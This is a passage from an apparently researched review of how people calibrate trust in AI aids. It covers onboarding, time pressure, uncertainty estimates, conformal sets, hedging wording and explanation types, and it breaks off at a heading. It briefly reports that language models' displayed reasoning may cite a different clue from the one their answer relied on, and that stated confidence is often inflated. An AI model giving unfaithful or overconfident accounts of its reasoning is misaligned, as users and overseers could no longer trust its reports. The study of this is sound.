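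Onboarding, the instruction people receive before first using a system, can also include examples of the system's errors. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants played a naval commander searching sonar images for mines. Before they used an automated aid, the experimenter told them that it was not perfect. They then saw examples of a mine it had found, a mine it had missed, an empty image it had correctly judged empty and a false alarm. Such a briefing takes minutes, but the experiment did not test whether the examples helped, because they were part of the general introduction.

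Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested onboarding directly in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI). They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK saw an AI's output on 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score based on how closely the picture matched the training data, and a heatmap. Participants rated how much they trusted the output and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

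The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five kinds of onboarding. One group saw no examples. Three others saw two confident outputs, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the output even though the lesion was the same.

It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident. The clearest difference was between the group that learned about the limitation and the group that saw no examples, and it appeared only in the case-by-case ratings. Even there, the two groups' calibration differed significantly on only three of six measures of the AI's performance for trust, and four of six for estimated accuracy. The type of onboarding accounted for about 3% of the variation in how closely these ratings matched performance.

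The set of 15 cases that a participant happened to see accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in calibration as onboarding did, and Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than onboarding. That comparison probably overstates the effect of experience. A participant who rated every output 70 would look well calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on one where it was right 50% of the time, without having learned anything from either. The set of cases accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

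Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that trust calibration improved over the 15 cases, but participants were not told the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The researchers also could not fit reliable models of calibration over time, so they relied on whether trust rose or fell. The result is a reason to doubt that short briefings are enough, but we can infer little from it about practice with feedback.

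The first few cases can affect a person's trust in an AI system more than later ones. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army Research Laboratory, reviews how trust changes over time. A person's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next. Failures change trust more than successes do, and the changes become smaller as the person gains experience. Someone who sees the system fail at the start may therefore be slow to regain trust in it.

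If a system is right 80% of the time, one new user in five will see it fail on the first output, and 36% will see at least one failure in the first two. Two colleagues can therefore form different impressions of the same software by luck. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, guarded against this by ensuring the AI's first two recommendations were the best available. A training exercise could instead give everyone the same ten cases, including two failures, before they use the system for real decisions.

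### Deciding against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues asked online participants to solve puzzles by using a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1 and an acceptable but inferior one scored 0.5. The AI's recommendations scored 0.70 on average. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and the reason for it alongside the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing these and could then change their answer. Participants under time pressure saw a clock count down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, but they could continue after it reached zero.

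In one experiment, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes with or without time pressure. Among those who saw the advice before answering, time pressure significantly increased how often they followed wrong or inferior recommendations. Under time pressure, this group was faster than participants who answered before seeing the advice and followed bad advice more often, but the two groups had similar accuracy.

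An earlier experiment with 159 participants alternated five-minute blocks with and without the clock. When people saw the advice first, they followed 51% of the bad advice without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who had worked with the clock kept working quickly after it was removed, which may have made the two conditions more alike.

Experts also respond to time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers calculated the weight that each person gave to the AI from the person's first estimate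 (*I*), the AI's estimate (*A*) and the final estimate (*F*):

*weight* = |*F* − *I*| ÷ (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but small increase. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, those weights give final estimates of 29.6% and 30.8%.

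The extra reliance was not clearly a mistake. Without AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points without a countdown and 15.3 with one. With AI, it was 11.7 without a countdown and 12.2 with one. The experts were therefore more accurate with both AI and a countdown than with neither, although seeing the same images a second time may have helped.

The averages also hide some harm. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert followed the AI from a correct estimate to an incorrect one. In 29, the AI led an expert from an incorrect estimate to a correct one. The harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. Their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it,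 but this difference may be due to chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) found a different effect in 302 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. In the time-pressure condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Some participants saw no explanation, others the words that LIME picked out as important, and others an explanation written by ChatGPT.

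Among people who received explanations, time pressure lowered both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and the drops were significant for the ChatGPT explanations. These participants rejected correct advice more often and gave up their own correct answers more often, so they were worse at telling good advice from bad. The ChatGPT explanations were unrelated to how the classifier worked, and ChatGPT could produce one for either answer. People who read quickly may have had less chance to notice a weak argument.

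Participants in the countdown condition took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 in the others, although the deadline allowed them most of that extra time. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse results to rushing. A visible countdown may therefore make people work faster than the deadline requires.

Time pressure can decrease people's reliance on a system as well as increase it. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was critical, and suggest that the effect depends on the task or its context.

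### When the system changes during use

Even experienced users need to notice when their experience with a system no longer applies. Marusich and colleagues describe how people's trust changes well after the system's trustworthiness has changed. In a rapidly changing operation, the system may have changed again by the time their trust catches up.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested one way to reduce the lag. Ice can make an aircraft stall, or lose lift, and their decision aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and respond to icing. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its current performance.

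The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. A pilot with no time to check advice before acting can still watch how the aircraft behaves and try a different response, but an official who has ordered an evacuation has less opportunity to do so. The groups were also small, and instructor pilots may be better than most users at combining a confidence display with the other information they can see.

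A continuous reliability display worked less well in a drone simulator. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), 116 online participants inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, and the researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75% of the time. The screen always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability, but participants who received no further help kept relying on it when they would have done better themselves.

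Other participants received a warning when they relied too much on the automatic inspection. The program gave the warning if it found that the person was more accurate than the automatic inspection in the current conditions, but the person had just chosen the automatic inspection and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The warnings led people to change their choices, and one of the four groups discriminated significantly better than the group without warnings.

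The warning worked because the program had figures for the accuracy of both the automatic inspection and the person. The researchers had set the inspection's accuracy and designed the task around the person's. In a real operation, a program would have to estimate both, and the conditions that make a model unreliable can also make its reliability hard to estimate.

A software update can also cause trouble, even when the new version is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should take account of what users have learned to expect. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of every 100 pictures wrong, and an analyst knows that all the errors are in pictures taken at night. She classifies the night-time pictures herself and gets them all right. An update cuts the errors to 15, but they are now all in daytime pictures, where she accepts the classifier's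 labels without checking. The classifier's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the combined accuracy of analyst and classifier has fallen from 100% to 85%. The analyst needs to know which errors are new, and she can't learn that from the overall accuracy figure.

### Whether speed and careful calibration conflict

Rapid trust calibration can seem almost contradictory because checking advice takes time, and someone without time may only be able to follow the advice or ignore it. The alien experiment offers some support for this objection. The table gives the average results under the time limit in the 159-person experiment, and the last column is a rough calculation from those averages.

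| How participants worked | Seconds per puzzle | Average score per puzzle | Bad advice followed | Approximate score in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 41 | 0.59 | – | 4.3 |
| Saw the advice with the puzzle | 39 | 0.72 | 56% | 5.5 |
| Answered first, then saw the advice | 56 | 0.75 | 42% | 4.0 |

People who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed less bad advice, but they treated so few aliens that their total score was lower than that of people who saw the advice immediately, and no better than that of people with no AI. In an emergency room where patients are waiting, showing the advice immediately might do more good. But it led to higher scores here because the AI was more accurate than the participants were alone, and someone using an unfamiliar system may not know whether it is more accurate than they are.

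The conflict is less severe if people do much of the calibration before the decision. Developers can measure a system's accuracy on different kinds of cases, and an agency can turn the results into a rule, such as always getting a second source for night-time images. The analyst then only has to notice that an image was taken at night. She can also practise on cases with known answers, which the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggests would be useful.

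There is little direct evidence that such preparation works under time pressure, and practising without that pressure may not be enough. In the alien experiment, how heavily participants relied on the AI in the first block predicted how heavily they relied on it later, but only among the 59 who started under time pressure and not among the 41 who started without it. The samples are small, but the results suggest that training should include realistic deadlines, because how people behave without a deadline may not predict what they will do in an emergency.

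Preparation also cannot cover failures nobody has seen, such as the one the coalition analyst faces when a vehicle has a new camouflage pattern. She then depends on an uncertainty estimate that comes with the output, and she has to understand it in the time she has.

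## Uncertainty estimates and how people read them

Whether an uncertainty estimate helps the coalition analyst depends on how the software worked it out and on what she thinks it means.

### How software estimates uncertainty

Most neural network classifiers already produce numbers that look like probabilities. The network gives each class a score, *z*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

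*p*(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ sum of exp(*z*) over all classes

If a network scores truck, tank and launcher at 3, 1 and 0, softmax converts those scores to 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that modern networks do not produce calibrated softmax values by themselves. Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant chosen using cases kept out of training. Dividing by 2 lowers the truck's share to 62.9%, although truck remains the network's answer. But the three shares must still add up to 100%, even if the picture shows a bus.

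An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. Suppose four networks judge whether a vehicle is a tank. For one picture, all four give a probability of 50%. For another, two give 95% and two give 5%. The average is 50% both times, but the networks agree that the first picture is ambiguous and disagree about the second. A standard calculation separates the two situations:

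*total uncertainty* = *average uncertainty of the members* + *disagreement between them*

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and each picture also has a total of 1 bit. For the ambiguous picture, all of it comes from the members' own uncertainty. For the disputed picture, 0.29 bits come from the members' own uncertainty and 0.71 from disagreement between them. Researchers usually treat the members' average uncertainty as aleatoric and their disagreement as epistemic. The method fails when the members share a weakness. For example, four networks that all rely on camouflage may give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

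Bayesian methods can do something similar with a single network. They give each of the network's internal weights a range of plausible values rather than one fixed value, then draw several sets of weights and compare the results. Tomsett and colleagues point out that this sampling requires more computation for each output, a drawback for a coalition that runs its models on low-power devices.

In evidential learning, the network outputs an amount of evidence, *e*, for each class. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. For *K* classes, let *S* be *K* plus all the evidence. Then:

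*b*(class *k*) = *e*ₖ ÷ *S*  and  *u* = *K* ÷ *S*

These are the quantities from the commander's three routes. Route A's values of 0.78 safe, 0.20 dangerous and 0.02 open correspond to 78 units of evidence for "safe" and 20 for "dangerous". Route C's values correspond to about 12 and 8. The network has to learn when to output low evidence values. In one version that Tomsett and colleagues describe, the network also trains on artificial inputs that a second model generates to be unlike the training data, which makes training more complicated.

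Conformal prediction can be added to any of these classifiers. It returns a set of possible answers, and the set is larger when the model is less certain. Cresswell and colleagues describe the basic procedure:

1. Engineers set aside labelled cases for calibration. For each one, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right class.
2. They choose a threshold that is high enough to cover the desired share of these scores. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, it is the 90th smallest score.
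3. For a new case, the software lists every class whose score is below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.80, the list contains every class with a probability above 20%. The picture with 84.4% for truck gets a set of one. A picture with 45%, 30% and 25% gets all three classes. The method guarantees coverage:

Pr(the right class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate that the engineers chose, 0.10 in the example. The guarantee holds for any model, provided that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, which means roughly that nobody could tell them apart statistically.

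### Estimates for language models

A language model's answer may contain several claims, and each claim can have many correct wordings. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts methods for estimating uncertainty by whether they use the model's word probabilities, its stated confidence or the agreement between repeated answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. A low probability may mean that the model does not know a fact, or that several words would fit equally well, as "take", "have" and "use" might in a sentence about a drug. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) warn in *I'm Not Sure, But* that this probability may not match what users understand by uncertainty, since a user probably wants to know whether the answer is correct.

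Developers can also ask the model how confident it is, in words or as a percentage. The stated confidence is easy to read but often too high. Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly, group the answers by meaning, and measure how many agree. If eight of ten answers name the same drug, the agreement is 80%. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it all ten times.

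### Measuring whether the numbers are right

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of model calibration. Engineers sort a model's outputs into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over all bins of (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |*accuracy*ᵦ − *confidence*ᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in a bin and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 200 outputs at 90% confidence and 150 of them are right. The bin's accuracy is 75%, so the gap is 15 percentage points. If the test has 1,000 outputs, this bin adds 200 ÷ 1,000 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the ECE.

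Calibration error can be much larger. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system must pick it from 24 similar ones. The AI's average confidence, based on its token probabilities, was 97%, but it chose the right piece only 53% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.44, which fell to 0.15 when the researchers asked it to divide its belief among the candidate pieces.

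A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence figures don't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its user learns nothing about which outputs to doubt. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence is always higher for right outputs than for wrong ones scores 1, and random confidence scores about 0.5. The puzzle model's stated beliefs scored 0.65, so in about a third of such comparisons the wrong placement had the higher confidence.

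Averages can also hide differences between groups of cases. In the worked example, the bin's 150 right answers might include 97 from 100 daytime pictures and only 53 from 100 night-time pictures.

Conformal sets have the same weakness, because their guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and for 70% of the hard ones, which make up the other 20%. Overall coverage is

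0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

The 90% guarantee holds overall, but in hard cases the set omits the right answer three times in ten, when a user would expect one in ten. Cresswell and colleagues warn that coverage may be lower for cases with large sets. Engineers can check for this problem if they have enough labelled cases, but only in groups of cases they have thought of. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran this check in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* and found coverage of about 95% to 98% in every range of set sizes they reported.

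The guarantee also no longer holds when new data differ from the calibration data, as they would for the analyst, though coverage can remain high. When Zhang and colleagues blurred photographs or added artificial snow and frost, coverage stayed at around 80% or more because the sets grew. For hard images altered in these ways, the average set had between 30 and 91 labels. If an enemy designed camouflage to make a network confidently wrong, the sets might be small and omit the right answer.

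### Percentages, frequencies and graphs

Even a correct probability is easy to misread. People often neglect the base rate, which is how common something is before any test. Suppose 1% of vehicles in an area are missile launchers, and a detector flags 90% of launchers but also mistakenly flags 9% of other vehicles. Many people would conclude that a flagged vehicle is probably a launcher, although the chance is only about 9%.

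The answer is clearer when the same facts appear as natural frequencies, or counts of cases. Of 1,000 vehicles, 10 are launchers, and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags about 89 of the other 990, so only about 9% of the flagged vehicles (9 of 98) are launchers. Tomsett and colleagues cite research in which such formats reduced some errors of this kind, and suggest that AI developers look for formats that suit how people think.

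Counts may help less in a typical confidence display. In the launcher problem, they help because they spare the reader a calculation, whereas a classifier that reports a 90% chance has already done the calculation. Counts could still make clear what the number refers to. "Of 100 past pictures with this score, 90 labels were right" describes a track record that someone can check, and it may prompt readers to ask whether today's picture resembles those 100.

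Graphs can also replace a percentage with objects that readers can count. In a quantile dot plot, each dot represents an equal share of the possible outcomes. If a river forecast has 20 dots and three are above the top of the flood wall, the chance of flooding is about 15%. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which these plots made people slow down and think more analytically about an AI system's house valuations. Slowing down is a disadvantage when someone has only ten minutes to order an evacuation.

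### Words and official vocabularies

Many people prefer words to numbers, and language models already hedge in words. People as a population broadly agree on the probabilities that terms such as "likely" stand for, according to earlier research cited in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), but two individuals may still differ. Intelligence agencies give certain terms fixed probability ranges to prevent misunderstandings. The table compares the ranges in the US Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) with those long used in the UK's Probability Yardstick.

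| US term | Probability | UK term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

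An American analyst would call a 42% probability "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". A coalition that turns a model's output into words therefore has to choose a vocabulary, and the simplest safeguard is to print the probability range beside each term.

Language models do not keep to any such scale by default. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists phrases that GPT-4o used on science questions, with a mean probability of 1.00 for "pretty sure" and only 0.68 for "almost certain", the reverse of what most readers would expect. Developers can train models to use a fixed list of expressions. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses one with 16, from "certain" to "impossible".

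Small changes in wording can have large effects on behaviour. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". A developer who uses "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" interchangeably could change how often people rely on the system by 16 percentage points.

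### Showing the two kinds of uncertainty

The analyst would have reason to act differently on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but there is little evidence on how to show her which one she faces. Tomsett and colleagues cite work by Fox and Ülkümen, who found that people tend to use words like "chance" and "probability" for unpredictable events, and "sure" and "confident" for gaps in knowledge. A display could start from this everyday distinction, with messages such as "this picture fits a truck and a tank about equally" and "the system has seen few pictures like this".

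Under the US directive, human analysts make a related distinction between how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgement. They may not state both in the same sentence. An analyst can call an attack "unlikely" and then add, in a separate sentence, that she has low confidence because her sources are poor.

Conformal sets do not show why a model is uncertain. A set may contain five vehicle types because the picture is blurred or because the vehicle is new to the model. A sharper picture would help in the first case, but the second requires someone who knows the enemy's equipment.

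### Do prediction sets help people decide?

A conformal set lists possible answers without their probabilities, so it is not obvious how a person should use one. Someone with calibrated probabilities and a clear idea of how bad each mistake would be can work out the best choice. But with the set "truck or tank", the probabilities could be 50% and 45%, or 75% and 22%, and the difference matters if mistaking a tank for a truck would be a serious error. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best use of a set "underdefined" for this reason.

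Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 450 online participants to name objects in pictures shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in Reddit comments, or classify names in sentences. For each task, one group had no help, a second saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The sets and the lists of three contained the right answer about equally often, but the sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

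The sets improved accuracy in all three tasks, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations compared with no help and by 0.4 to 0.7 compared with the lists of three. They had no consistent effect on speed. People gained most from sets with a single label, so much of the benefit came from cases where the model's uncertainty was low.

Participants chose answers from the set at a rate close to its stated coverage. In the emotion task, for example, both were 92%. This match holds only on average, so it does not show that participants rejected the sets that were wrong. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than the people it was helping. On the Reddit comments, it was right 67% of the time, while people with conformal sets were right 59% of the time. They could not simply follow the model because the researchers did not tell them which label it ranked first.

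Zhang and colleagues gave people a harder problem and found a less consistent benefit. They recruited 600 participants to label photographs from a list of 1,000 labels. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. The top answer and top ten came with softmax percentages, but the conformal set did not. Each person labelled 16 images, 12 of them artificially damaged. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct labels for some types of image. A dash means the paper's text gives no exact figure.

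| Type of image | Labels in average set | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, hard, smaller sets | 8 | – | 55.6 | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| Damaged, easy | 5 or 28 | – | 89.6 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| Damaged, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 45.1 |
| Damaged, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 51.1 |

For easy images, the top answer was always right, and a longer list only gave people more chances to choose badly. For hard, damaged images, the top answer was almost always wrong, and the sets helped people more than the other displays did. But in the last row, people with no AI did as well as those with sets, and people with the top ten answers did much worse than either group. Those ten answers included the right label only 20% of the time, so seeing them probably kept people from finding labels they would have found on their own.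 Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions for such images may be better.

The two experiments are compatible. With 10 or 20 possible labels, a set of two narrows the choice and is quick to read, but people have to search through a set of 91. Cresswell and colleagues also gave participants 20 practice cases and showed them the right answer after every decision, which probably helped them learn how useful the sets were. Neither study used experts or involved high stakes.

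Participants misjudged how useful the displays were. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who saw the top ten answers said they would pay an average of $1.84 to keep them for another round, and people who saw the sets said $1.78. But the sets had earned people slightly more in bonuses, about $0.98 above the group without AI, compared with $0.88 for the top ten. Both groups offered roughly twice the extra bonus their display had earned them.

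### When a language model hedges

A language model's style can affect readers' confidence in its answers, regardless of how certain the model is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared how confident models such as GPT-4o were in their answers with how confident readers were. People overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The gap narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence.

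Kim and colleagues tested hedges on 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", while others saw an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could follow links or search the web.

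First-person hedges made people less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it, and they helped people answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to people accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though this analysis was exploratory. People still relied too much on the AI in some cases.

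The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, accuracy would not have changed if people had simply agreed less with right and wrong answers equally. For accuracy to rise, people must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because the hedges made them check. The method might work less well for people who have no time or means to check.

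Villavicencio and colleagues looked at where in an answer to show uncertainty. They recruited 192 people in the United States who had degrees but did not have medical jobs, and gave them eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into reasoning steps, with a score for each step. A fourth saw red shading on the words to which the model gave low probabilities.

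People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the group without uncertainty information. The shading was meant to make people cautious, but agreement rose for wrong answers (from 52% to 57%) as well as for right ones (from 83% to 89%). One possible reason is that a few red words make the rest of an answer look reliable. A model can also assign high probability to the words of a false claim, which would leave the mistake unshaded.

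The diagram of reasoning steps did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but they checked its answers less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, the scores were a poor substitute for checking other sources, because they came from the same model that had made the mistakes.

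None of the displays reliably changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused the differences in behaviour, because each level used a different graphic and a different method of estimating uncertainty. Shaded words and a diagram might affect people differently even if they displayed the same scores. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design as realistic.

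Tests with newer models suggest that the main difficulty is getting them to express uncertainty where they are likely to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on recorded turns from their puzzle. When instructions became vaguer, the models' stated uncertainty rose along with their errors. But when the researchers added similar-looking pieces, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% and stated uncertainty barely changed. The models also seldom acted on their stated uncertainty, asking for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of instructions.

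The researchers then asked 210 people to read recorded exchanges and judge whether the AI had picked the right piece. People who saw only the AI's ordinary message accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Another group saw a precise description of the chosen piece, plus a hedge whenever the move was wrong. They accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

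Those hedges were perfectly targeted because the researchers knew which moves were wrong, information that is not available to any deployed system. When the hedges were based on the model's stated uncertainty, which detected errors only slightly better than chance, people still deferred to them and made no better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Participants were judging recordings, so the study does not show whether they would have corrected the AI in a live exchange.

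### When an accurate estimate does not help

A well-calibrated confidence estimate has little value if the person using it is weak on the same cases as the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 80 easy cases and 55% of 20 hard ones, and reports those percentages as its confidence. Someone who always follows the AI gets 72 + 11 = 83 cases right. Suppose they instead use their own judgement whenever the AI reports 55%. They get 87 right if they are correct on 75% of the hard cases, but only 82 if they are correct on half, one fewer than if they had always followed the AI.

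Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment, led by a different Zhang, in which confidence scores made people more likely to follow confident advice and less likely to follow unconfident advice. Participants' decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Cresswell and colleagues found the same overlap, since even people who had no help were less accurate on the cases for which the model produced large prediction sets.

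The estimate can still be useful if the person has another option. A radiologist who sees low confidence on a blurred X-ray may be no better at reading it than the software, but she can order another scan. In the example, if a second source is right on 90% of the hard cases, consulting it raises the score from 83 to 90. A designer therefore needs to know both how good the user's judgement is and what the user can do about a doubtful output. The analyst described by Tomsett and colleagues may be able to redirect a sensor, but someone with one camera and a minute to decide may not.

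People also weigh a system's stated confidence against what they have seen it do. Rechkemmer and Yin, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, found that an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its advice. Relying on observed accuracy is sensible when the record is long, but a new user who sees two early mistakes may ignore an estimate that deserves attention.

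Sometimes a better estimate would not change the decision. Suppose an evacuation costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent if the river floods. The official should order it whenever the chance of flooding is above 10%. If the tool reports 60% when the true chance is 40%, its calibration is poor, but she still correctly orders the evacuation. If it reports 5% when the true chance is 15%, the error is half as large, but she doesn't order the evacuation and leaves people in danger. The first error nevertheless adds more to an ECE averaged over all forecasts.

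## Explanations of an AI output and what people do with them

An uncertainty estimate can give the coalition analyst a reason to doubt a vehicle label, but it doesn't show her what to check. Developers add explanations partly to show users this. Experiments since 2018 have found that explanations often make people more willing to follow an AI system without making them better at catching its mistakes, though there are exceptions.

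### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it affected the output. For a loan application, it might show that income counted slightly in the applicant's favour and late payments counted heavily against them. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these scores with a rule from game theory for sharing credit fairly among team members.

For a picture, the scores become a heatmap. One way to make a heatmap is occlusion sensitivity:

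1. The software records the network's score for the answer it chose.
2. It blacks out a small square of the picture and runs the network again.
3. It notes how much the score changed, moves the square a little and repeats this across the whole picture.
4. It colours each region according to the size of the changes.

Suppose a network gives "launcher" a score of 0.90. If blacking out the camouflage lowers the score to 0.30 and blacking out the wheels lowers it only to 0.88, the camouflage will be bright on the heatmap and the wheels will hardly show.

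An explanation by example shows past cases that the system treats as similar. The analyst might see the three training pictures closest to the new one, with their labels. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) gives the example of a rejected applicant who learns that the system would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. A written rationale is an argument in ordinary language, such as a language model's statement that an exam answer is wrong because the student mistook a cause for an effect.

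These are all local explanations, each of which explains a single output. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example by listing how much a pricing formula adds for each bathroom.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, plausible if it convinces its reader, and useful if it improves the decision. It can have one of these properties without the others.

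The full list of weights in a large linear model is a faithful explanation, because the model only multiplies its inputs by those weights and adds the results. But as Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability*, nobody could realistically use such a list to check a decision. An unfaithful explanation can be more useful. Suppose a program finds the exit of a maze by a method nobody can follow, and a separate routine then draws a path to that exit. The drawing does not show how the program found the exit, but anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall.

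The heatmap that highlighted the enemy's camouflage was faithful but not plausible, and it helped the analyst because she could see that camouflage was a bad reason for the label. The ChatGPT explanations that Haduong and Smith tested were plausible but not faithful, and under time pressure they did more harm than good.

Many language models now display written reasoning with their answers, but a model may base its answer on one clue in the question while the reasoning cites another. Reading the reasoning cannot establish whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the cited fact and seeing whether the answer changes. People who use 2026 models are therefore safer treating displayed reasoning as an argument to check than as a record of what the model did.

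Trust ratings can measure how plausible an explanation seems, but they are weak evidence of how useful it is. In a simulated loan task, Sunny found that average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. Only 15 people took part, divided among four conditions, and Sunny reports their ratings but not whether they made better loan decisions.

### Early experiments

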